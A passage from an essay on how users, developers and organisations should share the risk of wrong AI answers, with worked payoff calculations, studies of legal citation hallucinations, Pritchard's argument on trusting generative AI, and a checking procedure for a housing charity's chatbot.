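Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. As in the tenant example, the user gains 1 by acting on a right answer and loses 9 by acting on a wrong one. Checking an answer always reveals whether it is right, but subtracts 0.5. The developer has trained the model to label each answer as high or low confidence. Of the 75 high-confidence answers, 72 are right, and of the 25 low-confidence answers, 8 are right.

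| What the user does | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 − 20 × 9 | −100 |
| Checks everything | 80 − 100 × 0.5 | 30 |
| Accepts the 75, sets aside the 25 | 72 − 3 × 9 | 45 |
| Accepts the 75, checks the 25 | 45 + 8 − 25 × 0.5 | 40.5 |

When the system's confidence is informative, a user who relies on it does better without checking any answers than by checking all of them. But a user who ignores it and accepts every answer still gets −100, the same result as if the developer had never trained the confidence.

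The user depends just as much on the developer. If the stated confidence were unrelated to accuracy, about 60 of the 75 high-confidence answers would be right and 15 would be wrong. A user who followed the same policy would get 60 − 135 = −75.

The best policy also depends on the stakes, which the developer doesn't know, and on how much each check subtracts from the result. If a wrong answer loses 0.1, accepting everything gives 78, while accepting only the 75 gives 71.7. If a wrong answer loses 99, accepting the 75 gives −225, while checking them and setting aside the rest gives 34.5. At the tenant's stakes, if each check subtracts 0.2 instead of 0.5, checking everything becomes the best policy, with a result of 60.

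In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested a similar combination on legal citations. Each of the 5,314 questions shows a passage from a US court opinion that cites an earlier case, with the description of what that case decided (the holding) removed. The model has to choose the right holding or answer that none of the options fits. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case.

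Six ordinary language models chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those 1,670 questions. Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30%. But it answered "none" in 26% of the questions where the right holding was available, compared with under 8% for every ordinary model. The most accurate ordinary model's wrong citations fell by half when its answers were accepted only if a decision model agreed. The other questions were left for a person to review.

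Demir scores each policy as *k* × wrong citations + needless reviews, where *k* is the number of needless reviews as bad as one wrong citation. When no correct holding was available, Jev made about 130 fewer wrong citations than Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best ordinary model. When one was available, Jev needlessly answered "none" at least 660 more times. On those two counts alone, Jev is the better choice if *k* is above about five. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of *k* for legal research, so a lawyer would have to supply it.

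### What a lawyer would need from a vendor

Courts have already assigned much of the work to users. The Unified Court System's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026), an order for New York's state courts, includes a model rule that judges may adopt. Under the rule, anyone who uses AI to prepare a court paper, including people without lawyers, must understand the tool's capabilities and limitations, carefully review the paper and independently ensure that it contains no fabricated material. Signing the paper certifies that the review took place.

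Looking up each cited case will usually expose an invented one, but a real citation can still mislead. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if the cited authority supports it in the relevant jurisdiction and at the relevant date. Demir reports that a public database lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, including 933 in which someone cited a real authority for a claim it did not support. These counts do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI.

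Williams finds three duties in the rules and guidance for New York lawyers and matches each to a concept from research on automation. The first, knowing a tool's limits, is a form of calibration, because the lawyer's confidence should match what the tool can do. The second, checking its output proportionately, requires knowing how reliable the tool is at each task. The third, reviewing output before relying on it, means accepting output that is right and rejecting output that is wrong. Williams sets requirements for a shared evaluation system, and these also imply what a vendor would have to publish.

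| Lawyer's duty | What someone has to measure | What the vendor would have to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Know the tool's limits | How often the tool fails at each task | Failure rates by task, with the version, jurisdiction and type of document tested |
| Check in proportion | How serious the failures are and how easily a lawyer can find them | Separate rates for invented cases, unsupported claims and missing authorities |
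| Review before relying | How often lawyers accept right output and catch wrong output | Results of trials in which lawyers reviewed output with known errors |

Suppose a vendor reports that 5% of its tool's citations are wrong. If the errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 64% chance of containing at least one. If lawyers catch 90% of wrong citations in trials, the chance that at least one remains after review falls to about 10%. A lawyer needs both the error rate and the catch rate to estimate this remaining risk and decide whether a second review is worth the time.

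Without such figures, organisations often write procedures. Williams describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in which a law firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently. One of the firm's lawyers filed hallucinated material anyway. The policy did not state how much checking that tool and task required.

Software can do some of the checking, but not yet enough. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested five models on legal document excerpts with planted errors. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score of 55.0% implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Liu and colleagues add that people without subscriptions to commercial legal databases are at a disadvantage when checking citations.

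For over a decade, courts have accepted software that searches large collections for documents relevant to a case. They have had good evidence for it, because lawyers can label a sample and measure how many of the relevant documents the software finds. Williams doubts that this approach would work for AI-generated documents, because each one is unique and checking it can take as much work as writing it. A vendor could still have experts grade a sample of similar briefs. The resulting accuracy rate would not show whether the next brief is right, but it would help a lawyer decide how carefully to check it.

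Vendors want lawyers to adopt their tools, so independent testers should repeat the measurements. Williams also recommends software that lets lawyers run standard tests on their own confidential documents.

### Whether generative AI can be a trustworthy source

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, an article in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, argues that a high accuracy rate would not make these systems trustworthy. When we trust a person as a source, we expect them to tell us what they believe. According to Pritchard, generative AI does not understand its output and so has no beliefs to report. That leaves the kind of trust we place in a device, such as a parachute, and he argues that generative AI does not deserve this either:

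1. It is appropriate to rely on a device only if the outcome is safe, meaning that it could not easily fail.
2. A high success rate does not guarantee safety. A parachute might open 99% of the time but come close to failing on every jump because of a design flaw.
3. Generative AI is usually accurate, but it imitates expert answers without any concern for truth, so it could easily give a false one.
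4. It is therefore not appropriate to rely on generative AI alone. Knowledge also requires safety, so nobody can gain knowledge just by trusting it.

The second step identifies a real weakness of accuracy rates. The 99% figure was measured under particular conditions, and a parachute that barely opens in those conditions may fail in slightly different ones. But suppose the tenant's answer has a 96% chance of being right in her own circumstances. Acting on it is then worth 0.96 − 0.04 × 9 = 0.6 on average, so she has a good reason to act even if she does not know that she can leave.

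Pritchard supports the link between knowledge and safety with the example of a lottery ticket. We would be appalled if someone tore up our ticket only because the odds of winning were tiny, and Pritchard explains this by saying that the person did not know the ticket had lost. The stakes could also explain our reaction. Keeping the ticket does no harm, while destroying it risks losing a fortune, so even very long odds do not justify tearing it up.

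The third step of the argument treats all answers alike. A model could not easily get a capital city wrong, but it may only be guessing when it gives an obscure person's birthday. Models' internal confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones better than chance, which is hard to reconcile with complete indifference to truth. The argument is stronger for a user who sees only the text, because she cannot tell which answers could easily be wrong.

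Pritchard leaves two options. Developers could make the answers safe. To show this, they would need both high average accuracy and evidence that right answers stay right when someone rewords the question or adds irrelevant details. Users could instead combine the answer with independent evidence, which can protect them if the answer is wrong. Reading the relevant statute would count, but asking the same model again would not, because it can repeat its mistake. A tenant who cannot interpret the statute needs someone else, such as the charity's adviser, to provide that evidence.

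### Disclaimers and education

A provider can fairly use a disclaimer to tell people that they are using an AI system and that it makes mistakes, but this doesn't help them identify which answers are wrong. General warnings have had weak and mixed effects in trials. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues (2023) in which such descriptions helped people catch an AI system's errors in three kinds of task. A charity could, for example, warn tenants that its chatbot often misreads a particular clause, but only if someone has measured how often this happens.

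A provider also cannot count on a disclaimer to shift the loss to the user. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity.

Advertising can also undo a disclaimer. Blanchard and colleagues note that people have less reason to check a tool that its provider promotes as reliable. They cite DoNotPay, which paid $193,000 after US regulators objected that it had, without evidence, marketed its chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer.

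Education can teach people how to check AI answers if they have the time and the sources. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) describes a 13-week university course on using AI to review research. Students' average confidence in detecting hallucinations rose from 2.88 to 4.08 out of 5. But the course had no comparison group, and the survey did not test whether students detected more hallucinations. If their skill rose less than their confidence, they could become more willing to accept wrong answers.

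The course also taught students to match their checking to the tool. They should verify every reference from a general chatbot, but Gogovi considers it enough to check a quarter of the details that a specialised tool extracts from papers. If two of 20 extracted details are wrong, checking five at random has only about a 45% chance of finding at least one of the errors. Whether checking a quarter is enough depends on the tool's error rate and the cost of a mistake, and a course cannot supply either figure for every tool and task.

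### A procedure for an organisation

*Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026) recommends that policies treat responsibility "as a function of control". It also suggests replacing instructions such as "verify AI outputs" with a statement of who must check what, and against which sources. A housing charity could apply this to its chatbot as follows:

1. **Setting the threshold.** The manager responsible for the advice service sets a threshold for each kind of question, counting the tenant's losses as well as the charity's. Tenants with more at stake can ask for a stricter one.
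2. **Measuring.** The vendor publishes failure rates by task and announces every change to the model. A housing lawyer with no stake in adopting the chatbot grades a random sample of its answers to real tenants, and repeats this after each change.
3. **Checking.** A named adviser checks answers that fall below the threshold against the lease and current law before the tenant sees them. The adviser also checks a few answers above it at random, to find errors that the confidence score missed.
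4. **Bearing the loss.** The charity compensates tenants who lose money because of answers it released unchecked. Its contract requires the vendor to cover losses caused by misleading failure rates or unannounced changes.

The last step gives the charity a reason to pay for the others, because a charity that has to cover the tenant's whole loss does not gain by skipping the check, unlike an employee who bears only a small part of that loss.

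However, a charity that cannot afford this liability may withdraw the chatbot, and some tenants have nowhere else to get help. Williams cites an estimate that low-income Americans receive too little help, or none, with 92% of their civil legal problems. If going without an answer would cost a tenant a further £100, the threshold falls from 90% to 80%. The manager therefore needs to know what other help tenants can get before setting it.
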